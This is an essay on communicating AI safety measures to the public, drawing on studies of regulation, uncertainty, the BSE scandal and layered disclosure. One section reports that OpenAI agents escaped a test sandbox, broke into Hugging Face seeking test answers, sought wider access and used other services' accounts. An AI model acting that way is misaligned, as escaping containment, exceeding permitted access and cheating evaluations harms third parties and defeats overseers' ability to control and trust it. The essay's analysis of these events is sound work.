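| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to do 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Free training for farmers in safe use | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
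| Ban plastic containers for food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

Relatively modest steps made all three groups less keen on strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

Whether those people were complacent depends on how much the voluntary step achieved. In the car example, existing rules already required an average of about 39 miles per gallon, or 2.6 gallons every 100 miles. A law requiring 60 miles per gallon would save 0.9 of those gallons. If companies had already reached 50, the law would save only about 0.3, so people could reasonably care less about it. If companies had only promised 40, the law would still save more than 0.8, and there would be almost no reason to drop it. Modest steps were enough to weaken support for the law, which is therefore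 some evidence of complacency. But the question did not mention the existing rules, and it introduced the promise with the statement that companies sometimes "do more than what the government requires". People could easily have mistaken 40 miles per gallon for a big improvement.

The results may not carry over well to AI. Respondents had to suppose that the companies kept their agreements, but many people doubt that AI companies would. Five of the six proposed laws were bans, so the nearest equivalent in AI is a ban on building more powerful systems, which is far less popular than compulsory testing. Voluntary agreements on AI have covered only some developers, which should weaken the effect if the pattern holds. That would be reasonable, since the risk from the other developers remains.

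Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They reasoned that people might see less need for a law once companies seem to be managing a problem, or that the companies' action might make people notice a problem that needs regulating. The results suggested that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics.

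The two sets of results may differ because people were judging different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already started doing. Such a law looks affordable, because somebody is already complying, and it stops competitors from undercutting those who do. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step. If this explains the difference, an announcement that AI companies test their models voluntarily could raise support for compulsory testing while lowering support for a temporary ban. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, but it would be easy to test.

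### Saving energy and removing carbon

The largest experiments on crowding out concern people's own actions. Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) describes survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Some participants, chosen at random, first filled in a checklist of what they had done to save energy after the shutdown of the Fukushima nuclear plant. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, they were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

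Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel that there had been enough progress. The effect was larger among people who had done more, which is consistent with this, but they might also have felt that they had done their share and that it was fair for somebody else to pay. They could feel that way without seeing the risk as any smaller. When Werfel asked instead about a single easy action, such as recycling, the fall in support was not statistically significant overall, but support fell by 15 percent among people who thought recycling was important.

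*Priming for individual energy efficiency action* (2022) extends the idea to farming. People who first thought about cheap ways to cut emissions in agriculture were less supportive of national climate policy. But the public can do little about the safety of advanced AI, so a checklist of household actions has no obvious equivalent there. These studies show that a sense of progress can weaken support for a policy, but they don't show whether news of someone else's progress does the same.

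In the main experiment of Hornsey and Fielding's *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting global carbon emissions. The optimistic message left people less worried and less motivated to act than the pessimistic one did. The pessimistic message may have caused part of that gap by frightening people, so the result does not show that good news is worse than no news. Still, a government that replaces a warning with a progress report should expect some loss of public urgency.

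Carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide back out of the air, is a better parallel for a technical safety measure. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support*, gave 984 US adults information about different forms of it. Some of that information indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions, by making climate change seem less threatening. This is the best evidence here for the way reassurance is said to weaken demand for rules. However, the researchers assigned the reading at random but not the sense of threat, so people who felt less threatened might have differed in other ways. The information could also have raised support in some other way, by enough to leave total support unchanged.

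Much the same team later ran two more experiments, which varied whether people also read about the effects of climate change, such as heat waves and floods. This time they did not find that reading about carbon dioxide removal reduced support for climate policy, according to *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, from CLOSUP, a policy research centre at the University of Michigan, where some of the researchers work. Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) describe the wider literature as mixed because learning about carbon removal lowers support for cutting emissions in some studies and raises concern about climate change in others.

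### How a first step could build support for the next

Safety measures can depend on one another, though the argument for crowding out treats them as substitutes. A law against releasing models that fail a safety test is useless if nobody tests them. A testing institute's results show which models are dangerous, and its staff can say what powers they lack. Companies that have paid for testing may want their competitors to pay too. Someone who hears about the institute could therefore reasonably become more supportive of a strict law.

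Hearing that something works may also help people who have given up. The extended parallel process model predicts that people avoid a subject when they see no effective response to the threat, and people who avoid the subject of AI risk are unlikely to demand laws about it. A first successful rule could strengthen the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, that belief was associated with more support for slowing AI down.

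The most relevant experiments are the two by Buell and colleagues, in which seeing the government at work increased support for public programmes. If people reliably took visible work as a sign that government had done enough, support should have fallen. But neither experiment measured support for a stricter rule to deal with a danger, and problems such as potholes don't frighten people much.

Some evidence points the other way. Hornsey and Fielding found no sign that news of progress made people feel more able to solve the problem. People who trust governments more also tend to be less keen on slowing AI down, so an announcement that raises trust could lower demand for rules even while it makes rules look more workable. Crowding out demand for rules therefore seems possible but far from universal, and a message's effect probably depends on what people think the next rule would add.

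### Explanations could cut either way

Nobody seems to have measured support for rules after explaining an AI safety measure, so the effect of technical explanations is more speculative. If McCall and colleagues' results on enclaves carry over, an explanation reassures people only about the danger the measure addresses. Explaining red teaming might therefore reduce demand for a rule against dangerous chatbot answers but have little effect on demand for rules on job losses or company conduct.

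An explanation could also increase demand for a rule by exposing a gap. Someone who reads that engineers block requests that previously got past a model's safeguards may wonder what happens if the company refuses to block them. The announcement that an institute tests the most powerful models is less likely to raise that question. If people assume that a failed test prevents release, the announcement could reduce demand for a law by making them think it already exists. Researchers could check this with a survey question about what people think the law requires.

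### Telling complacency from a reasonable update

Support for a rule can fall without people having been misled. Suppose that AI causes 100 units of harm a year, and that a proposed rule would halve whatever harm remains but have drawbacks equivalent to 30 units of harm. With no other measure in place, the rule would prevent 50 units and be worth having.

If we generously assume that planted flaws resemble real ones, that each accounts for the same share of the harm, and that companies fix everything the testers find, then 10 units of harm remain after testing by the institute that found 18 of the 20 planted flaws. The rule would prevent only 5 of those units, so it is no longer worth its cost. After testing by the institute that found six, 70 units remain, so the rule would prevent 35 and is still worth its cost. A reasonable listener would stop supporting the rule on hearing about the first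 institute but not the second, whereas a complacent one would stop supporting it in both cases.

To tell these listeners apart, researchers would need to describe each institute to a different group, ask people how much harm they think remains, and then ask whether they support the rule. They could also tell some of the people who heard about the weak institute how much it misses. If support for the rule recovered among those people, the original message had misled them. If it didn't, they may have opposed the rule for some other reason, such as its cost.

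It would also help to ask about a rule on an unrelated danger, such as AI in hiring. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks give people no reason to worry less about hiring, so if support for the hiring rule fell, that would suggest people had become less worried about AI in general. The researchers would need to ask separately about a ban on releasing models that fail the tests, because such a ban becomes more useful as the tests improve. In a single question about "more regulation", a rise in support for one rule could hide a fall in support for another.

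## How trust holds up when limits are admitted or measures fail

An accurate message can still lead people to expect too much of a safety measure. People who hear "The institute tests the most powerful AI models" may think the problem is under control. The 62-word account of red teaming ends with the claim that each round leaves fewer ways to cause harm, and a reader could easily take this to mean that almost none remain. If a tested model later does serious damage, people will judge the speaker by what they took the message to mean.

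The speaker could reduce this danger by adding a sentence such as "Testing cannot prove that no dangerous behaviour remains." That might reduce support somewhat now but preserve trust later. Researchers have tested both effects, mostly with official statistics and vaccines.

### What an admission costs at first

How much trust is lost by admitting uncertainty seems to depend on the wording. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some read a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

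The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers of the official report by 0.28. The range made no significant difference to either. Across all their experiments, which involved 4,249 people online and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, ranges had only minor effects on trust, even on contested topics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people and similarly found that a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

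In a second experiment, trust did not fall steadily as the stated uncertainty grew, whether the text gave wider ranges or changed "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower". Nor did people clearly see the figure as more uncertain. They noticed the doubt but paid little attention to how much there was, possibly because they had nothing to compare it with. These results cast doubt on the idea that the vague sentence lowered trust for a sensible reason, by making people imagine an error larger than the roughly 5% shown by the range. A range may therefore preserve trust without making it better calibrated.

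Admitting a known weakness is different from admitting that an estimate is uncertain. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports that in these experiments, saying a vaccine was less safe or effective than a flu vaccine reduced acceptance only slightly more than vague reassurance that it was "sufficiently effective".

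Admitting uncertainty can also make a speaker seem more honest but less competent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early research by Johnson and Slovic on environmental health risks. In one study, most people took a range of estimates as a sign that the government was honest. In a follow-up, people were evenly split on its honesty, and about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. Seeming less competent would be a problem for an AI testing institute, whose main claim to public trust is that it knows how to find dangerous behaviour.

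Speakers can also admit too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a clear statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports a study in which nearly 3,000 Americans read versions of the text. Those who read the new version saw vaccines as riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the agency less. The new text expressed far more doubt than the evidence justified, whereas statements about most AI safety measures are more likely to express too little.

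### When bad news follows

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested the later benefit directly in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). In November 2020 they asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would let the government lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

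The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had heard the confident announcement (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55). The cautious announcement was also wrong, because 40% lies outside its range, but people seem to have given some credit for its caution.

However, besides giving different numbers, the confident announcement also promised an end to restrictions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of admitting uncertainty from the benefit of promising less. This hardly matters for a government announcing an AI safety measure, since it should probably do both. A bigger limitation is that the "later" news came only minutes afterwards, when people could still remember exactly what they had heard.

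Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner test with 2,165 UK residents in December 2020. Everyone in the main comparison received an estimate of either how well a hypothetical vaccine worked or how often it caused serious side effects. Some also received a range, and others received both a range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, an update put the result at the bad end of that range.

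At first, giving a range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. The only significant negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. That explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later. After the update, people who had seen either kind of range for effectiveness were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen a single figure. The result for side effects was similar but not quite significant.

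The ranges had less effect on how people rated the vaccine itself after the update. People who had seen them were more likely to call the bad news "as expected", perhaps because the range had prepared them. Explaining the reasons for the uncertainty made little difference. If that holds for AI, a speaker can admit a limit without a long technical explanation.

But Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the speaker after the bad news, so their study supports only part of the claim. Batteux and colleagues cite related work showing that forecasters who had admitted uncertainty kept more credibility after a terrorist attack. Forecasters who had not admitted uncertainty lost trust when investment returns disappointed, and people blamed them but did not pull out their money. Research on geological forecasts found no such difference.

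A rough calculation shows why the wording matters. Suppose that admitting doubt in words immediately lowers trust in the speaker by 0.28 standard deviations, as in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, but prevents a loss of 0.34 if bad news arrives. The admission then raises expected trust only if bad news is more than 82% likely. If giving a range barely lowers trust, it is worth doing even when failure is unlikely. These figures come from different studies, and 0.28 may be too high, because the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues found no significant loss of trust in the source from words either.

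*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% said that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so this is weak evidence about causes. Still, it gives some reason not to hide a safety measure's limits in an explanation that few people can follow.

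### Official reassurance about British beef

Outside the laboratory, the best-known example of reassurance going wrong is probably the British government's messaging about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British vets identified the disease in 1986. In February 1989 a committee of scientists told the government that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Official statements emphasized that the risk was remote and mostly left out the warning.

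In November 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle organs thought most likely to carry infection, including the brain and spinal cord. When a cat developed a disease similar to BSE in May 1990, the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. But in 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has since killed 178 people in the UK.

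*The BSE Inquiry*, the 2000 report of the official inquiry led by Lord Phillips, concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmist overreaction. It found most of the safety measures sensible, though some came late and officials enforced them badly. But it called the "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. In 1996 people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about risk.

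The inquiry also found that the government had not told the people carrying out and enforcing the precautions about the possible risk to humans. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule is a formality has less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, so overconfident messages may weaken a measure as well as trust in it. We can't conclude from one case that candour would have worked better, because an early admission of doubt might have wrecked the beef trade and damaged trust anyway.

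Parts of this story apply to AI. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and an AI company that tests its own products has a similar conflict of interest. In both cases, safety depends on work the public cannot see.

BSE differs from AI in other ways. It took years to cause visible illness in people, so for a long time nobody could prove the reassurance about beef wrong, whereas an AI failure can become public within days. People can't opt out of being targeted by an AI-driven cyberattack the way worried shoppers could stop buying beef. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so an accurate statement of a safety measure's limits can quickly go out of date.

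### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test system and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident".

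OpenAI's announcement described what had happened and listed actions such as tighter controls on its research systems and stronger protections for future tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Executives at other AI firms still wanted to know more, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

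OpenAI published its report on August 26, alongside an independent one by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. In a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring. The company's account had changed considerably since July.

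| Subject | OpenAI on July 21 | OpenAI's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the tests | The tests "run in a highly isolated environment" | Agents had been getting around the restrictions since May |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity | A team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related problem in early July did not know how serious they were |
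| The agents' aims | They were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Cheating on the test was still a main motive, but some agents had turned to gaining access for the group |
| Other services | Not mentioned | Agents had also used four accounts on four other services |

OpenAI admitted some uncertainty by calling its first findings preliminary, and correcting them was better than leaving them alone. The claim about isolation is harder to defend because it confidently described a safety measure, in the present tense, in the same post that reported the measure's failure.

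California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Lawsuits give companies a reason to admit less, because a frank statement may help the other side in court. The vaccine experiments did not include this legal risk.

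### What the polls can show about the break-in

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about trust in AI companies or in safety testing both before and after the break-in, so it is unclear whether the break-in lowered that trust. The closest match is a broader question from the Quinnipiac University Poll. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March.

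This does not show that the break-in had no effect. Six months of other news separated the two polls, and people may reasonably see an attack on a software company as irrelevant to their daily lives. Other autumn results, such as the 64% in AP-NORC's poll who thought AI was developing too fast, measure opinion only after the break-in. This evidence is not enough to attribute any change in opinion to the break-in.

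Many people may not have known about the break-in. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it before, and a script that used it proved persuasive there. A failure can damage trust only among those who hear about it, and people who learn of it from a campaigner's script may react differently from those who read the company's own account.

### Whether the trade works for AI

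For vaccines and official statistics, stating limits as a range usually does little harm at first, and one small experiment suggests that it preserves some trust in the speaker later. Admitting known drawbacks can reduce support immediately. Nobody seems to have shown either result for an AI safety measure.

The nearest AI studies test how describing problems affects trust, but not how trust holds up after a failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports that describing the benefits of AI in routine government tasks raised trust in government compared with describing human management. When the descriptions instead drew attention to the tensions in handing decisions to AI, trust fell below the level for human management. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that a fuller account of chatbots' health risks lowered trust. Both studies described problems with AI itself rather than the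 limits of a safeguard.

Some information may have little effect on trust. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, in which general information about ethical AI barely changed trust or policy support. People's existing trust in government and AI, and their privacy concerns, predicted both better.

What worked for vaccines may also be hard to copy in practice. A vaccine trial produces a range because researchers can count infections among people like those who will get the vaccine. An AI institute can report that its testers found 18 of 20 planted flaws, but it may have no sound way to turn that into a range for the dangerous behaviour they missed, since nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble real ones. It would then have to admit the most important limit in words, and in the experiments on statistics,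 admitting limits in words did more damage to trust.

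## What policymakers must weigh when choosing a message

An official with one minute on the radio must decide whether to use ten seconds of it to explain what a safety measure cannot do. Nobody seems to have tested that choice for AI. The official can draw on experiments with legislators, privacy notices and medical leaflets, but will have to reason through whatever those experiments don't cover.

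### What a short message can still include

A short message is more likely to be heard, but it leaves listeners unable to tell a strong measure from a weak one. It may also hurt the government later if the measure fails and people feel misled.

But lack of space is often a poor excuse. The imaginary 62-word announcement of AI testing ended with "Ministers receive regular reports, and the institute will expand the programme next year." If the tests were voluntary, an official could replace that with "Companies may release a model that fails, but the institute publishes every result." Both sentences have 13 words. Readers of the new one would learn that the tests aren't binding, and reporters would have a claim to check. It is also less reassuring, which is probably why a press office would prefer the original.

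A message can cite how much work an agency has done without telling people much. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. To judge whether those evaluations make anyone safer, people would need to know what they found and what companies did in response. The agency's name may also go out of date, making the message harder to check. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the news page of its parent agency, NIST, now lists recent work under "CAISSI".

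### How much to reveal

A full technical account lets outside specialists find mistakes, but it may also help attackers. If testers publish the exact requests that got past a model's safeguards before engineers have blocked them, anyone can use those requests in attacks that harm other people. Publishing the test questions lets companies train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. A company that has to describe its defences may also give competitors something it paid to develop.

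Secrecy shifts the loss to the public, which can't tell careful companies from careless ones, and to the careful companies, which get no credit. It also helps companies hide weak measures. Policymakers can limit the damage by deciding separately whether each detail should be disclosed. An attacker gains little from learning who ran the tests, how many flaws they found or what happens to a model that fails. The exact requests that exposed the flaws are more useful to an attacker, at least until engineers have dealt with them. An independent reviewer could examine those requests in private, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer, and the experiments on certification labels suggest that such a review mainly reassures people who already do.

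### What catches a legislator's attention

Officials also have to explain AI to legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) used a field experiment to compare how legislative offices respond to stories and to expert information. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received factual information with a link to a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

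*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports how many offices clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI, after receiving different emails. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased this engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, regardless of party.

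The increases are relative, so the absolute differences may be small. If 10% of the control group had engaged, 12.8% and 13.4% of the other two groups would have done so. More importantly, a click shows that somebody in the office was curious, not that a legislator understood anything, trusted the sender or voted differently. The emails offered general information about AI and did not describe a safety measure, so the experiment doesn't compare action messages with technical explanations. It does suggest that officials need not choose between a story and the facts to get attention, and could use a story to introduce an explanation.

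Legislators' responses also vary. Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports an experiment in which 6,509 state legislators received emails about childhood trauma. Including local economic figures made only Democrats more likely to open the message. The 2021 results may also be out of date. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes an early period of AI lawmaking in which compromise was common and lawmakers deferred to nonpartisan experts. Expert information may have less effect once an issue divides the parties.

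### What an official needs from a safety case

Someone who must decide whether a company may release a model might receive a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe enough. The full argument can be long and technical, and Barrett and colleagues point out that executives and senior officials often lack the training to follow it.

Officials without training in computer science can still judge parts of a safety case. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, one claim is that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the company switches the system off within one more. They raise two possible doubts. New kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks,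 and managers may come under pressure to keep the system online. Officials can see that either problem could delay the shutdown beyond seven days, and they may understand the pressure on managers better than the engineers do.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a visual summary that shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. They also want "unacceptable risk" defined, for example as a stated chance of losing more than a stated sum. For some readers they suggest a "safety-case on a page". Such a page saves officials time, but the public bears the loss if it omits a doubt that turns out to matter. A single score would make such an omission more likely, so the main doubts should probably appear next to the claims they call into question.

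These recommendations come from general research on communicating risk, and Barrett and colleagues did not test their summary on officials. They recommend testing it in a randomised trial, checking that decision-makers understand the key message and figures without other material, and keeping the people who designed the summary out of the testing.

Giving each audience its own message can help everyone, as long as the messages differ only in detail. British officials changed the substance when they mostly left the scientists' warning out of their public message about BSE, and this harmed the public, who were eating the beef.

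### The harm a message names

An announcement about a safety measure usually names a danger as well as a response, and some dangers get far more attention than others. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the strongest and the weakest with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last.

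This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message as persuasive. But it measures only how messages compare. If a message about jobs led 4 in 100 people to sign a petition and one about extinction led 1, the ranking would be the same as if the figures were 54 and 51. Participants in the study had no petition to sign. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation's effect on support for a petition did little to predict its effect on signing.

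The focus groups also cast doubt on the study's ranking of jobs as the best theme for mobilising people. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote each message. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and without it people picked messages on that theme as strongest and weakest about equally often. The study is decent evidence that Americans find jobs and children more compelling than extinction, but it is little help in estimating how many would act.

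An official has to cite a harm that the measure addresses, even if the public cares more about another. If an announcement opens with job losses and then describes tests of whether AI systems help with cyberattacks, some listeners will notice the mismatch, and the rest may think the tests protect their jobs. Harm to children is easier to match with testing, since a government could test whether chatbots encourage self-harm, which parents already fear.

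### A short statement with the detail beneath

Layered communication seems to avoid the choice between a short message and a full one. People first see a brief statement of action and can then open an account of the mechanism, the evidence and the limits. The UK government takes a similar approach to describing the algorithms it uses in decisions, such as tools that help staff assess whether people qualify for benefits. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has a plain-language tier for the public and a detailed tier for experts, and the policy includes steps to protect sensitive information. The government has since required its organisations to use the standard, as Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains.

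The drawback is that few people open the second layer. In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) asked 2,274 people in Germany to try what they thought was a new fitness app. Some had to click a link to read a privacy notice of about 55 words, roughly as long as the two sample messages about AI testing. Others saw the notice on its own screen, or in pieces at the bottom of several screens. In *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013) recorded which parts of a layered information sheet about a blood-pressure study people opened. *Effects of a non-standard information leaflet on patient recruitment in acute care* reports how often people used a leaflet's QR code to open a video.

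| Study | What people could open | How many did |
|---|---|---|
| Ebert and colleagues | A short privacy notice | 16 of 652 (2.5%) |
| Kirkby and colleagues | Any information at all | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Kirkby and colleagues | The detail in the standard paper sheet | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Kirkby and colleagues | The most detailed layer | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| The leaflet study | A video | Opened 15 times, with 262 patients in the group |

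None of these studies were about AI safety, and people may be more curious about a danger in the news than about a fitness app. Still, officials should assume that most people will see only the top layer.

People can miss important information when it sits behind a link they don't open. Half of the links in the fitness app led to a notice with alarming contents, including that the app sent users' speech to servers in Russia and never deleted it. Yet people who had only a link trusted the app about as much as people who had no notice at all. When the alarming notice had its own screen, trust was 1.33 points lower on a six-point scale. People who saw no notice also tended to guess that the app treated their data well. An organisation that puts bad news behind a link can truthfully say that it disclosed the news, even though almost everyone will still assume the best.

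In a seemingly more encouraging result, Kirkby and colleagues found that people who had opened nothing scored 11 out of 15 on a test of understanding, the same as those who had received the layered sheet. But the researchers suspected that people were drawing on general knowledge, for example that medical studies keep records confidential, and suggested that a standard sheet might only need to point out what people would not expect. The study was also low-risk, and a nurse explained it before anyone took part.

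Most people know little about AI testing, and many may assume that a model must pass its tests before release. The top layer of a message should therefore include the fact people are most likely to get wrong, even if it is the least welcome. Researchers could find that fact by asking people what they believe after reading a draft.

The lower, more detailed layers of a message are still worth writing. In *Testing approaches to sharing trial results with participants*, patients at sites with a fuller web page were more likely to say they had learned everything they wanted to know, and found the results no harder to understand. More detail may not increase trust, however. *Disclosure of research results* describes a randomised study in which extra medical information made no significant difference to trust in researchers, although about a third of all participants wanted more information than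 they got. If a million people see an announcement and 2.5% open the detail, it will have 25,000 readers, including some reporters or specialists who can warn the others.

### A current official example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes short summaries of its work with fuller posts beneath. A summary from October 26, 2026 describes a test of "pretraining data filtering", which means leaving dangerous material out of the data a model learns from, on AI models that work with proteins. AISI found the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Anyone can attempt fine-tuning, or further training, on these models because their weights are public.

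| Feature | What the summary gives a reader |
|---|---|
| Who acts | AISI ran the test, but it doesn't name anyone who uses the safeguard |
| Whether the measure is binding | Nothing |
| How it works | A technical name and no explanation |
| What evidence supports it | A verdict without figures |
| What it cannot do | A clear limit, for readers who know what fine-tuning is |

The best thing about the summary is that it states the limit in the top layer, which many official messages would not have done. But AISI says it shares its work accessibly "so everyone can benefit", and few people outside the field could follow this summary. A plainer version might read: "Developers can leave dangerous material out of the data that a biological AI model learns from. In our tests this worked, but people who download the model may be able to restore the missing knowledge with further training." That is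 38 words, nine more than the original, and it roughly explains the mechanism. AISI could add a sentence on whether any developer has to do this.

### Whether it is fair to choose words because they persuade

Testing messages on the public raises an ethical objection. An official who tries ten wordings and keeps the one that wins the most support would choose the same wording whether or not the measure works. People's agreement then reflects how well the official writes, and the official has steered them instead of giving them the information they were owed. The objection is stronger against governments than against campaigners, because governments cite public support as a reason to impose rules on everyone.

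Every message has some framing. An institute can report that its testers found 18 of 20 planted flaws or that they missed two. Both statements are true, but they will probably leave different impressions, and an official who picks one by instinct is still choosing a framing. Barrett and colleagues accept this and choose words for their effect. They recommend stating the chance that a harm will happen, since stating the chance that it won't may encourage people to take more risk.

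Officials can't avoid framing, but that doesn't make every framing fair. They can give both numbers. Wording that helps people see a risk accurately is easier to defend than wording that wins support by leaving them with a false belief.

Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is harder to judge. They take the risk of extinction seriously but advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting rules will also protect people from catastrophe. They are open about this, and some of the rules they have in mind, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, could plausibly help protect people from both chatbots that harm children and far more dangerous systems. But those rules seem unlikely to save many jobs, and someone who signs a petition because she fears for her job, and gets safety tests, could reasonably feel used. The researchers also warn that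 such campaigns could stall at shallow measures that calm the public. If that happened, the campaigners wouldn't get the protection from catastrophe they wanted either.

Officials can reduce the problem by testing whether people understand a message before testing whether they support it. Suppose an institute tries three announcements of voluntary tests. The first gets 74% support, but 60% of its readers wrongly believe that a model that fails cannot be released. The second gets 68% support and misleads 15%, and the third gets 61% and misleads 14%. An official who first rules out any wording that misleads more than a fifth of readers will choose the second. Preferring it to the third is fair because the two inform people about equally well. An official who looks only at support will choose the first, but its six-point lead over the second depends on a misunderstanding.
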